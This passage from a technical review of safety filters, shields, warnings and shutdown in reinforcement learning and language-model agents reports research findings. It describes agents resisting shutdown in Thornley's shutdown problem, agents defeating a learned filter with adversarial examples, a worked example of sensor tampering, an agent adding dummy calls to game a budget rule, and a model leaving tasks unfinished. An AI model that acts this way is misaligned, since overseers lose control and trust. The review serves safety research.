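In the invented example, a fixed penalty makes proposing 95 better than proposing 110, but it doesn't make 96 better than 110, because both trigger the same penalty. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction makes 96 better than 110 too, so the agent has a reason to move back towards the safe set even before its proposals are safe.

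In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested this kind of penalty on a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, but its position limits were 5% tighter than the path, so following the path exactly would break them. A filter planned 20 steps ahead and made the smallest change that kept the drone within its limits. Each correction reduced the drone's reward by α times the square of the correction's size, where α is a penalty weight (not the α in the barrier rule).

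The table shows average returns for agents trained with the filter. Each figure covers five training runs, and the maximum possible return was 250.

| Penalty weight α | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A designer who tested these agents only with the filter on would choose a weight of 1, because it gave the highest return, but that agent scored only 31 without the filter. Raising the weight to 10 reduced the filtered return by less than 2% and, on average, removed the agent's dependence on the filter. Unfiltered returns at that weight still varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 50, compared with 14 with the filter on.

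Even the agents with high returns all broke limits when tested without the filter, although those trained with larger penalties did so less often. An agent can therefore learn to do its task without a filter and still depend on one for safety.

The penalty also reduced *chattering*, in which an agent keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back, a visible sign of hovering near the limit. When the penalty weight was raised from 1 to 10, the measure of how abruptly the drone's controls changed fell from 7.5 to 3.8. It was 16.4 for agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty and then tested with the filter.

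Agents trained without the filter also show why designers train with one. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added the filter to these agents, their return fell from 222.1 to 200.2 because they hadn't learned to fly with it. During training, they broke limits on 83% of steps, compared with about 0.2% for agents trained with the filter. On a real Crazyflie drone with the filter on, agents trained with the filter and a penalty weight of 1 averaged 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for those trained with neither.

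### A proof that filtering need not cost performance

Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent trained with an ideal filter can do as well as the best safe policy. An ideal filter blocks every action that would leave the largest possible safe set and changes no other action. The theorem also requires that training starts inside the safe set and that the filter, the reward and the way the environment responds don't change over time.

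The proof compares two versions of a task. In one, the agent may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may propose any action, but the filter replaces unsafe ones. Any policy from the first version earns the same reward in the second, because the filter leaves safe actions alone. Any policy from the second version, combined with the filter, carries out only safe actions, so some policy in the first version earns the same reward. The best achievable reward is therefore the same in both. If training gets within 1 point of the best filtered reward, the agent and filter together are also within 1 point of the best safe policy's reward.

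This result is compatible with the dependence that Hamilton and colleagues found, because the theorem applies to the agent and shield together and assumes the same shield stays on forever. In the invented example, an agent that proposes 110 and one that proposes 95 are both optimal while the shield is on, so the theorem doesn't distinguish them. Dependence appears only when someone removes the shield or it fails.

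The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy quickly, or that a real filter will be ideal. Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car from Safety-Gymnasium. One simulated a fallback policy until the car stopped, since a stopped car is always safe in those tasks, and it allowed no violations across five seeds. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. Agents trained with either filter earned returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered agents.

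A filter that is too strict keeps the agent safe but can rule out the best safe policy. Eisele and colleagues accept this at first, because they assume the designer has no reliable model of the system. Their filter learns a model from data and avoids states where the model is uncertain as well as states that lead to failure. As the agent collects more data, the model improves and the filter allows more, so an agent that relies on the filter is relying on a boundary that moves outwards during training. In tests on a cart-pole and a simulated walking robot, this method reduced failures in training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods.

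### Intervening gradually

Last-moment switching can make it hard for an agent to learn from interventions. While the backup is in control, the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent proposed, so a slightly unsafe proposal and a reckless one have the same result. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, instead blend the agent's action with that of a safe controller:

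executed action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × safe action.

The safe controller's weight, λ, rises from 0 well inside the safe set to 1 at the set's edge, where the controller takes over completely. The agent's proposed action therefore still affects the outcome through most of this zone, and random exploration shrinks as the agent nears the edge.

Cao and colleagues compared this method with last-moment switching on a cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The safe controller always steered the cart towards the centre of its track, while the task was to hold it 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from the centre. With switching, interventions became less common at first, but when the target was 0.1 or 0.2 m away, they levelled off after about 20,000 steps and the agent stopped improving. With blending, the agent relied less and less on the safe controller.

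A sharpness setting p controls how suddenly λ rises. With half of the safety margin left, the safe controller has a weight of 27% when p = 2 but only 2% when p = 8. Cao and colleagues let the agent learn p with the rest of its policy. As the task target moved further from the centre, the agent learned a larger p, which delayed the correction until the agent was closer to the edge. In effect, it narrowed its warning zone when early corrections interfered with reward, but it couldn't remove the full intervention at the edge.

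The gradual method had no violations in any of four simulated tasks. In the hardest, flying a drone to a target, it earned a return of 741, while switching earned 17.5 and averaged 50 violations. But switching did slightly better at regulating blood glucose, also without violations.

#### Training the policy to anticipate the filter

Another approach is to train the agent directly to propose what the filter would have done. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, add an *anticipation loss* that penalizes the squared distance between the policy's average action and the filtered one. The filter uses a neural network to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright over a set period, and corrects the robot's actions when the prediction worsens.

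In simulation, robots trained this way completed more episodes under random pushes and noisy actions than robots with no filter or with a filter that predicted only one step ahead. Predicting half a second ahead worked best, while a full second tended to make the filter too cautious, which reduced returns and sometimes success. These comparisons changed both the filter and the training penalty, so they don't show how much the anticipation loss contributed. The filter also stayed on during testing, unlike in the dependence study.

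### Agents that stop triggering the shield

Some agents learn not to trigger a shield at all if the penalty for triggering it is large enough. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to balance a pendulum, a cart-pole and a simulated drone while updating their controls as rarely as possible. Waiting longer between updates earned more reward but made it harder to stay balanced. The agents lost 100 points whenever the shield handed control to its backup. The researchers tested 11 settings for the size of the waiting reward, and agents trained with SAC finished with no interventions at any setting in all three tasks.

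The same penalty didn't work for every learning algorithm. When waiting earned a lot of reward, agents trained with DQN waited too long and kept triggering the shield, which reduced their overall reward. At every setting on the pendulum, PPO agents either updated as often as possible or kept triggering the shield. Haroon and colleagues suggest that SAC and DQN have an advantage because they store past experience and can learn repeatedly from rare, heavy penalties.

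A shield that rarely intervenes in normal conditions may still be necessary. One cart-pole agent triggered its shield on about 0.04% of steps. When Haroon and colleagues reduced the simulated mass by 30% without retraining the agent, the shield intervened on about 14% of steps and the average wait between updates fell by 37%, though the system stayed stable. Training with masses that varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity with almost no loss of normal performance.

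## Do agents test where the limit lies, or act on the warning and the stop themselves?

An agent that doesn't know where a limit lies can gain a lot by probing for it, especially if a warning lets it search without being stopped. Some learning algorithms are designed to sample at the edge of the known safe region, but there is little direct evidence that agents probe after training. Agents can also learn to avoid or seek the stop itself, depending on whether their rewards are positive or negative and on the learning algorithm.

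### What a warning is worth to an agent that doesn't know the limit

Suppose the invented agent again earns x points per step at level x, without noise, in runs of 50 steps. Reaching the stop ends the run. The agent knows only that the stop is equally likely to be at any whole level from 81 to 100, so it can safely stay at 80.

With a warning added 5 levels below the stop, the agent climbs from 75, one level at a time, until the warning fires. If it fires at 87, the stop is at 92, so the agent can run at 91 indefinitely. Averaged over all possible stops, it runs at 89.5 instead of 80, a gain of 475 points over 50 steps. If the 50 steps include the climb, the gain falls to about 367. Probing is therefore worthwhile unless the agent loses about that many points by triggering the warning.

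If each step in the warning zone instead carries a fixed penalty of more than 5 points, the agent does better just below the warning line, where it averages 84.5. It therefore probes once to find the line and then stays just below it.

A wide warning zone also speeds up the search. If the agent reaches 80 and sees no warning, the stop must be above 85, so the agent can jump to 85, and then to 90 and 95. Once the warning fires, the agent tries a few lower levels to find the exact line. Searching this way raises the average gain from about 367 points to about 446.

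Without a warning, the agent can find the stop only by hitting it. Moving from 80 to 81 gains at most 50 points but has a 1 in 20 chance of losing a run worth about 4,000, an expected loss of 200. The agent therefore stays at 80, so in this model the warning makes probing worthwhile.

The calculation changes if the agent has many runs with the same limit. Even if it scored nothing in the run that hit the stop, nine later runs at 475 extra points each would make up the loss. Training often lasts for thousands of episodes, so a learner has time to recover from many stops.

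### Algorithms that sample at the edge

Engineers who tune a real drone have to avoid those stops, because one bad setting may crash it. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for better settings while trying only those it predicts are safe. The original version defined safety as a minimum level of performance. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended it to several separate safety limits and used it to tune the controller of a four-rotor drone.

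The algorithm starts from settings known to be safe, though they may perform poorly. After each trial, it updates a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values for each setting's performance and safety. A setting counts as safe if even the low end of its safety range is above the threshold. Among the safe settings, it picks out those that might perform best and the *expanders*, which are those that might enlarge the safe region. It then tries whichever of these is most uncertain.

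*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that expanders naturally lie near the boundary of the safe region. When expanding the region, the method in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) chooses the most uncertain point on the boundary itself. The exploration rule in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) would, if used alone, keep sampling near the boundary until the region could grow no further, then measure the boundary very precisely before turning to the interior. The full method therefore adds a second rule that looks for the best setting.

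The condition for adding a new point is simple in some versions. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) certifies a state s from a known safe state s′ if

l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

Here l(s′) is the low estimate of safety at s′, L is the maximum rate at which safety can change with distance, and h is the safety threshold.

Suppose the invented agent's stop is at 100 and the agent can measure its safety margin, which is 100 − x. It doesn't know this formula, but it assumes that the margin shrinks by at most 2 for each level it climbs. Its low estimate is always 1 below the true margin. At 80 the low estimate is 19, so the agent can certify levels up to 89.5. It can then move to 94.25, about 96.6 and about 97.8. Each move halves the distance to 99, so the agent gets very close to the stop without ever passing 99, even though no reward draws it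 there.

The guarantee depends on the assumptions being correct. If the margin really shrank by 3 per level, the stop would be below 87 and the agent's first move, to 89.5, would cross it. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), some popular versions of SafeOpt don't use a limit on the rate of change when they compute the safe region. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that SafeOpt finds the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point, so it may never find a better one beyond an unsafe region.

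An agent can explore safely while staying away from the limits. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a barrier penalty to keep its policies at a distance. Under the paper's assumptions, with high probability, every policy the method adopts keeps at least a set margin from every limit, and every variation it tries keeps at least half that margin.

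### Probing after training

Designers build exploration into training, and it normally ends when training does. For a deployed agent whose policy no longer changes, probing would instead mean acting in order to find the threshold during its current run, and then using what it found.

Training could produce such an agent by accident. If the stop in the example moved to a new random level in every episode, training would reward the rule "climb until the warning fires, then go up four more levels". A network that had learned this rule and could remember where the warning fired would keep probing after its weights were fixed.

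The evidence is much stronger for probing built into an algorithm than for probing by a finished policy. SafeOpt and related algorithms sample near the edge by design, and their developers support them with proofs and robot experiments. The experiments on warning zones and shields weren't designed to detect the second kind. Panchal and colleagues, for example, moved the start of their warning zone only between training runs, so each robot had a single fixed threshold and nothing to find out by probing.

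### When ending the run pays

An agent may also seek or avoid the stop for its own sake. The faulty warning that deducted 120 points on every step made ending the run the better choice, and an ordinary task reward can do the same if most steps earn less than zero.

Hamilton and colleagues guarded against this in the pendulum task of their shield study. The original reward subtracted points for tilt, speed and effort, so the best possible return was 0, and breaking the tilt limit ended the 200-step episode at once. The researchers added 5 points to every step, which raised the maximum return to 1,000 and made most rewards positive.

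Their trained agents had an average return of about 988, which would have been about −12 without the constant. An agent that tipped the pendulum over in three steps and lost 2 points on each would have a return of −6 without the constant, better than balancing for the whole episode. With the constant, its return would be 9, far worse than 988.

This was a precaution and not a finding, because Hamilton and colleagues didn't report agents trained without the constant. It also can't have mattered for their PPO agents on this task. According to the published settings, those agents used a discount factor of zero, so they were trained to maximize only the current reward, regardless of how long the episode lasted.

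A penalty for ending the episode also works if it is large enough. If every step earns r and an ending costs F, an agent with discount factor γ prefers to end the run when

r / (1 − γ) < −F.

With r = −0.1 and γ = 0.99, continuing is worth −10, so the agent would be better off ending the run if the penalty were 8 points, but not if it were 12.

Adding a constant to the reward at each step can backfire in tasks the agent is supposed to finish. In the same study's docking task, a successful docking earned 1 point and ended the episode. An extra 5 points per step would have rewarded the spacecraft for staying away as long as possible.

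### Learning from interruptions

A stop that a person triggers can distort learning even when the task reward is correct. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for 0.6 points or carry boxes in from outside for 1 point. The designer wants it to work outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it in. Each step outside then earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

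Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, after any number of interruptions, it still eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's actions with those of another policy, such as one that steps back from a cliff.

Their small example shows how an agent can fail this test. One action earns 0.9 points and leaves the agent where it is. Another earns 1 point but takes the agent to a place where an operator may force it to make a move that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, repeating the first action is worth 1.8. The second route is worth 2 without interruptions, but no more than 1.75 if the operator interrupts at least half the time. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore keeps repeating the first action and never goes where the operator might interrupt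 it.

#### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Q-learning passes the test and Sarsa doesn't, for the same reason that they learn different routes beside a cliff. Sarsa's estimates include both random moves and moves that an operator forced, while Q-learning's leave out both. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes Sarsa. After an interruption, the changed version bases its estimate on a next move drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

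These proofs assume that the agent can reach every state from every other state, so no interruption is final. They also require some randomness in whether each interruption takes effect, because if an operator always stopped the agent at the same place, it could never explore beyond that place. Q-learning does learn to avoid a hard stop that ends the episode, because the agent loses the reward it could have earned afterward.

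*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that a method's response to interruptions depends on whether the actions changed by the interruption enter its calculation. The response does not depend simply on whether the method is *off-policy*, like Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, or *on-policy*, like Sarsa. The table gives the paper's results for four methods, including *evolution strategies*, which try out many policies and keep whatever raises the total reward.

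| Learning method | Avoids situations where overrides happen | Chooses actions now so as to escape an override |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Sarsa, using a next action from its own policy | No | No |
| Sarsa, using the next action actually carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the method gives the agent an incentive to behave this way, though the agent may not find a way to do so.

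Ignoring interruptions is a problem when the agent is supposed to learn from them. A Q-learning agent that an operator pulls back from a cliff edge may return to the edge again and again, because it values the route as if nobody would intervene. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent that ignores changes to its actions also won't learn to avoid breaking the motors that carry out those actions. A designer has to decide whether each intervention should affect what the agent learns.

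#### Interruptions and PPO

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could be made safely interruptible. Many robots now train with one of these methods, PPO, which makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. If a recovery controller chose the actions, PPO adjusts the policy as if the policy had chosen them.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) removes this error by leaving the recovery controller's steps out of the policy update, while still counting the rewards that followed. The agent still had a reason to avoid interventions, because time under the recovery controller earned no task reward during training.

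In the hardest simulated task, 8.7% of recovery attempts ended in a fall. The full method reached the target reward in all ten training runs, compared with two of ten for a version that kept those steps. Across three robots, the full method had between 21 and 255 times fewer falls in training than ordinary PPO. However, ordinary PPO had no recovery controller, so much of that difference may come from simply having one.

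Interruptions are harder to handle when the agent has advance warning. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that learns it will be interrupted at a certain time. It shouldn't resist, but it should prepare, to minimize the harm to its work. An agent that ignores interruptions altogether has no reason to prepare for one, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

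### Agents that can influence a shutdown button

The results so far concern how agents learn. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) instead asks what an agent with settled preferences would do if it could affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone (*Leave*), make a press less likely (*Prevent*), or make a press more likely (*Cause*). The choice has no other effect on what happens later.

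Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do after each outcome.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to influence the button.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind chance moving from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
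- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, and Cause if it prefers the opposite. Suppose the agent values staying on at 100 and shutting down at 40, and the chance of a press is 50% under Leave, 10% under Prevent and 90% under Cause. The three options are then worth 70, 94 and 46, so Prevent is best. If the two values were swapped, Cause would be best. The pendulum that gains by falling over is a simple case of an agent that prefers shutting down.

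An agent could avoid both problems by being indifferent to the button, but Thornley argues that useful agents rarely will be. For example, an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer might discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long run, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent can compare any two outcomes, it can be indifferent between the runs in at most 6 pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. A third theorem shows that agents patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to influence the button later.

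If influencing the button means giving up reward, an agent can use a warning to decide when to do it. In the example, the agent loses 60 points of value if it is shut down. If Prevent cuts the chance of a press by four-fifths, it saves 2.4 points when that chance is 5% and 24 points when it is 50%. An agent that has to give up 10 points to prevent a press would do nothing until a warning raised its estimate of the risk. The warning is therefore useful both to an agent trying to avoid the stop and to one trying to finish its work in time.

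#### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the theorem but argues that it leaves out the request to shut down. An agent that generally prefers to keep running may still prefer to stop when asked, because the request is evidence that continuing could do serious harm. If the request lowered the value of staying on from 100 to below 40 in the example, the agent would prefer shutdown.

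Thorstad also questions the third assumption, because an agent that cares about what people want won't be indifferent between obeying a request and resisting it, even if everything afterwards is the same. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure they had trained an agent to have a strong and general enough aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that such training is needed only if the agent would otherwise ignore emphatic requests, which is much worse than sometimes failing to do what people want. He thinks more support is needed for the argument, based on the theorem, that AI could cause a catastrophe because nobody could switch it off.

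In experiments, some language models acted to keep working after being told of a coming shutdown, but Thorstad points out that clearer instructions largely removed this behavior.

His argument from evidence is strongest when a person asks for a shutdown and gives a reason. An automatic limit on time or energy gives little evidence of whether the agent is doing harm. An agent that treats requests as evidence might therefore comply with a worried operator but still try to bypass a timer.

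Thorstad also criticises a remedy by Cullen and colleagues, who built on Thornley's work and trained agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. In one small grid world, an agent can collect both coins if it first presses a button that extends the run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent always presses it, but an agent trained this way does so only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad considers this a large loss of reward for the sake of safety. Some of that loss seems unavoidable, because an agent that always lengthened its run when doing so earned more reward would also have a reason to resist being stopped.

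### Gaming the measured signal

Agents have also got round stops and filters in ways that nobody intended. Orseau and Armstrong mention a program, described by Murphy in 2013, that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Pausing made the stack of blocks no safer, but it prevented the event that counted as a loss, so a record of games lost would have made the program look successful.

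Langlois and Everitt cite a case closer to a safety filter, in which Saunders and colleagues (2018) used a learned filter to block dangerous actions. The agent learned to defeat the filter with *adversarial examples*, inputs that cause a neural network to make mistakes. Ordinary training is enough to produce this behaviour if getting past the filter raises the reward, even if the agent is never told that the filter exists. Both examples show that agents can learn to get round a stop or a block, but not how often they would game a graded warning.

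Q-learning does not solve the problem when the warning carries a penalty. Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning ignores changes to its actions, but they assumed that the reward stays the same. A penalty changes the reward, so a Q-learning agent has as much incentive as any other to make the warning read low.

Suppose the invented agent loses 2 points per step for each unit its sensor reads above 80. Without tampering, it stays at 80 and earns 80 points. Now suppose it can make the sensor read 3 units too low by giving up 1 point per step. It can then run at 83 without a penalty, because the sensor still reads 80, and earn 82 points after subtracting the point it gave up.

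Raising the penalty from 2 points to 100 wouldn't change this, because the agent isn't receiving the penalty. The designer would have to make the tampering harder or less rewarding, or check the level with a second sensor that the agent can't affect.

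## What do language-model agents do as a token or context limit approaches?

Language-model agents have reacted in opposite ways to an approaching limit. Engineers at two companies found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed or stopped while it still had room to work. But other models, when researchers asked them to judge runs that were going to fail, usually still expected success after 60% of the budget had been used. Training with penalties for exceeding a budget helps agents stay within it, though not always.

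Token and context limits are hard stops that can come with soft warnings. The *harness*, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, can show the agent a running count or send it a notice as the budget shrinks. When the budget runs out, the harness cuts off the work.

A token budget limits the total number of tokens an agent uses. This total can only rise, so every long run passes through the warning zone. The share of steps in the zone is therefore a poor measure of hovering. Unused budget and task completion are more useful measures.

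A context window is different because space in it can be freed. The window holds all the text a model can refer to at once, including the response it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends *compaction*, in which the harness replaces earlier text with a summary, as the main way to handle long conversations. An agent that has filled 180,000 tokens of a 200,000-token window might then continue from a 20,000-token summary.

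The stops also differ in severity. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget, which was in beta on Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and two versions of Claude Opus. The model sees a countdown of its remaining tokens, updated as it thinks, calls tools and reads the results, so that it can pace itself and finish gracefully.

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a hard limit in dollars. Once a session's cost reaches the limit, the platform lets the current request finish, then pauses the session until someone raises or removes the limit. An agent has much less reason to rush before this kind of pause than before a stop that ends its run.

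### A notice after every tenth of the budget

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact wording and timing of the warnings in one current scheme. The scheme's budget counts language-model calls, not tokens, so two runs with the same number of calls can use very different amounts of text.

The agent learns its total budget at the start. Each time it uses another tenth, the harness adds a line with the number of calls used, the total and the number remaining. When nine tenths are gone, the harness sends one message, beginning "FINISH NOW", to tell the agent to submit its best answer on that turn. It also warns that the system will otherwise submit the most recent piece of work, which may not be the one the agent prefers.

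Dahal and colleagues used a budget of 1,200 calls for ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild a program by running it and observing what it does. With this budget, the updates come every 120 calls and the instruction to finish comes at 1,080. A controlling agent assigns the work to coding agents called workers, each of which can make many calls.

The harness checks the budget only between rounds of work, so the controller can miss the warning. If a run has used 1,070 calls and the controller starts a worker that needs 150, the run passes both the warning at 1,080 and the hard stop at 1,200 before the controller can respond. A controller whose workers use many calls therefore has to stop early.

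Agents that receive the same kind of notice can use very different amounts of their budget. Dahal and colleagues compared two controllers that both knew how much budget remained. One chose each action in a single step of one long conversation. With GPT-5.5, it used only about 216 of the 1,200 calls (18%). A run of that length gets one budget update and ends long before the instruction to finish.

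The other controller worked in stages, reviewing progress, proposing options, weighing them against the remaining budget and then assigning the work. It used between 89% and 101% of the budget, depending on the model. With GPT-5.5, it passed 71.5% of the hidden tests, compared with 63.7% for the simpler controller. These averages don't show how often agents obeyed the instruction to finish, because an overrun could come from a worker that was already running.

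With Opus 4.8, the simpler controller also used a smaller share of its budget when the limit was looser, averaging 376 of 400 calls but only 768 of 1,200. It may have stopped when it judged the work good enough, regardless of how much budget remained. Its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3% with the higher limit, so most of the extra calls brought little benefit.

#### Work that the budget doesn't count

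A comparison system in the same study could write Python code as well as call language models, and its budget counted only the model calls. The researchers wanted it to solve problems through model calls, so they rejected any block of code that didn't contain one. The system added dummy calls to satisfy the rule and kept solving the problems in Python.

This behavior gamed a work rule rather than a warning about the budget, but it shows how much an agent can do that a budget doesn't measure. Dahal and colleagues eventually replaced the workspace with one that rejected loops and arithmetic.

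### Stopping early: "context anxiety"

Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition's researchers saw the model begin to summarize its work and make quicker decisions as it neared its context limit. It also took more notes for itself. Some of this is sensible preparation, since an agent about to lose its working memory should save what it needs.

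But the model also cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even with plenty left. It consistently underestimated its remaining tokens, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Engineers call this behaviour *context anxiety*, but the name describes what the model does and isn't evidence that it feels anxious.

To stop the shortcuts, Cognition switched on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000 tokens. At the cap, the agent had filled only a fifth of its apparent window. It stopped taking shortcuts and returned to its normal behaviour.

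This resembles a test that sets an agent's clock wrong without moving the real stop. The real cap stayed at 200,000 tokens while the apparent limit rose to a million, and the model behaved according to the apparent limit. The result would be stronger with counts of unfinished tasks in each mode and a check that the larger window changed nothing else about the model.

The remedy also removes the warning's benefit, because an agent that believes it has 800,000 tokens left has no reason to save its notes before the harness stops it at 200,000. The harness then has to control when summaries happen. Cognition's researchers said they now had to plan for both the model's own summaries and when they needed to intervene.

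#### Anthropic's experience

In March 2026, Anthropic described the same behaviour in its own work on coding agents that run for hours. Compaction wasn't enough to prevent it with Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent continued from a shortened history instead of starting fresh.

Anthropic solved this by clearing the context completely and starting a fresh agent. The old agent left a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. This worked, but it made the harness more complicated and added tokens and delay to every run. It also relied on the note, since anything the old agent left out was missing from the new agent's context.

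The behaviour largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed the restarts and let the agent run as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's later *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as gone and the restarts as "dead weight". Its engineers had tried Opus 4.5 in the same harness, so the improvement probably came from the model, though the two models differ in many other ways.

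Agents with context anxiety pull back from the limit instead of hovering near it. A record of limit violations would not include this behavior, because the harm shows up only as unfinished work.

The evidence consists of engineers' observations, not controlled experiments. Both companies saw the problem in Sonnet 4.5 and changed their systems to get around it, so one company's harness is unlikely to be the only cause. Neither account gives a rate, such as the share of tasks the model left unfinished with a given amount of space remaining.

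### Do models know how much they will need?

To pace itself, an agent needs to know how many tokens it has left and how many the task will take. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates of future resource use from five models: GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

They used four kinds of task:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens.
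- Search-R1, in which the agent finds and combines several pieces of information, with a limit of 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench, in which it fixes reported faults in software, with a limit of 160 turns.
- Warehouse, in which it manages stock for 24 simulated weeks, with limits on money, time and storage space.

Each model first attempted a task with no budget limit while the researchers recorded its actions and costs. They then replayed the record up to each turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. The researchers did this for 64 runs per model on SWE-bench and 128 on each of the other tasks.

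On runs that ended in failure, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the final fifth. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated their remaining usage more often than they overestimated it.

Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how many tokens it had left, which is a reason to stop early, whereas the models in *BAGEN* underestimated how many they needed, which has the opposite effect. An agent could make both mistakes at once, so tests need to measure the two estimates separately.

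Being good at a task didn't guarantee good estimates. On Search-R1, Opus 4.7 solved the most problems (75.8%), but Sonnet 4.6's estimated ranges contained the true cost more often (36.5% of the time, compared with 23.1% for Opus). Later predictions in a run weren't always better either. When Lin and colleagues scored predictions of success or failure from every turn instead of only the first, Gemini's score rose 21.9 points on Sokoban, while Qwen's fell 12.5 points on SWE-bench.

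#### Stopping at the model's own verdict

Lin and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model called its task impossible. The last column shows how often a model gave that verdict during a run that later succeeded.

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
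| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The token savings seem large for models that recognize failure so late. One reason is that a few long runs can account for many of the tokens. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved 64% of the tokens by stopping 58% of the failed runs, so the runs it stopped must have been longer than average. The savings were largest on Warehouse and SWE-bench and almost zero on Search-R1, where most runs were too short for a verdict to help.

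*BAGEN* measures agents' predictions, not how they act under a live limit. The agents worked without a budget constraint and made their estimates afterwards, from a replay. Lin and colleagues chose this design because making an estimate uses tokens, which would have been mixed with the tokens used for the task. An agent might correctly judge that it is about to fail and still carry on, or it might rush once the limit is real.

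#### Teaching a model to estimate

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these predictions about Sokoban. Learning from examples raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting resource use was harder. The ranges it predicted contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after examples and reinforcement learning.

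Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. The model either declared every task impossible or exploited the scoring with answers in an invalid format. Skills also transferred poorly between tasks, with trained models moved between Sokoban and Search-R1 keeping only 17% to 36% of their score on the original task.

### What showing the budget changes

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their *Budget Tracker* on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. Each agent could use each tool only a limited number of times. The tracker adds a short block of text after every tool result, showing how many uses the agent has made and how many remain.

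With a limit of 100 uses per tool, the tracker raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12.6% to 14.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 12.2% to 14.0%. Each figure is an average of three runs, and some gains are about as small as the variation between runs.

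The effect was clearer with a tight limit. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp:

| Limit per tool | Tracker | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |
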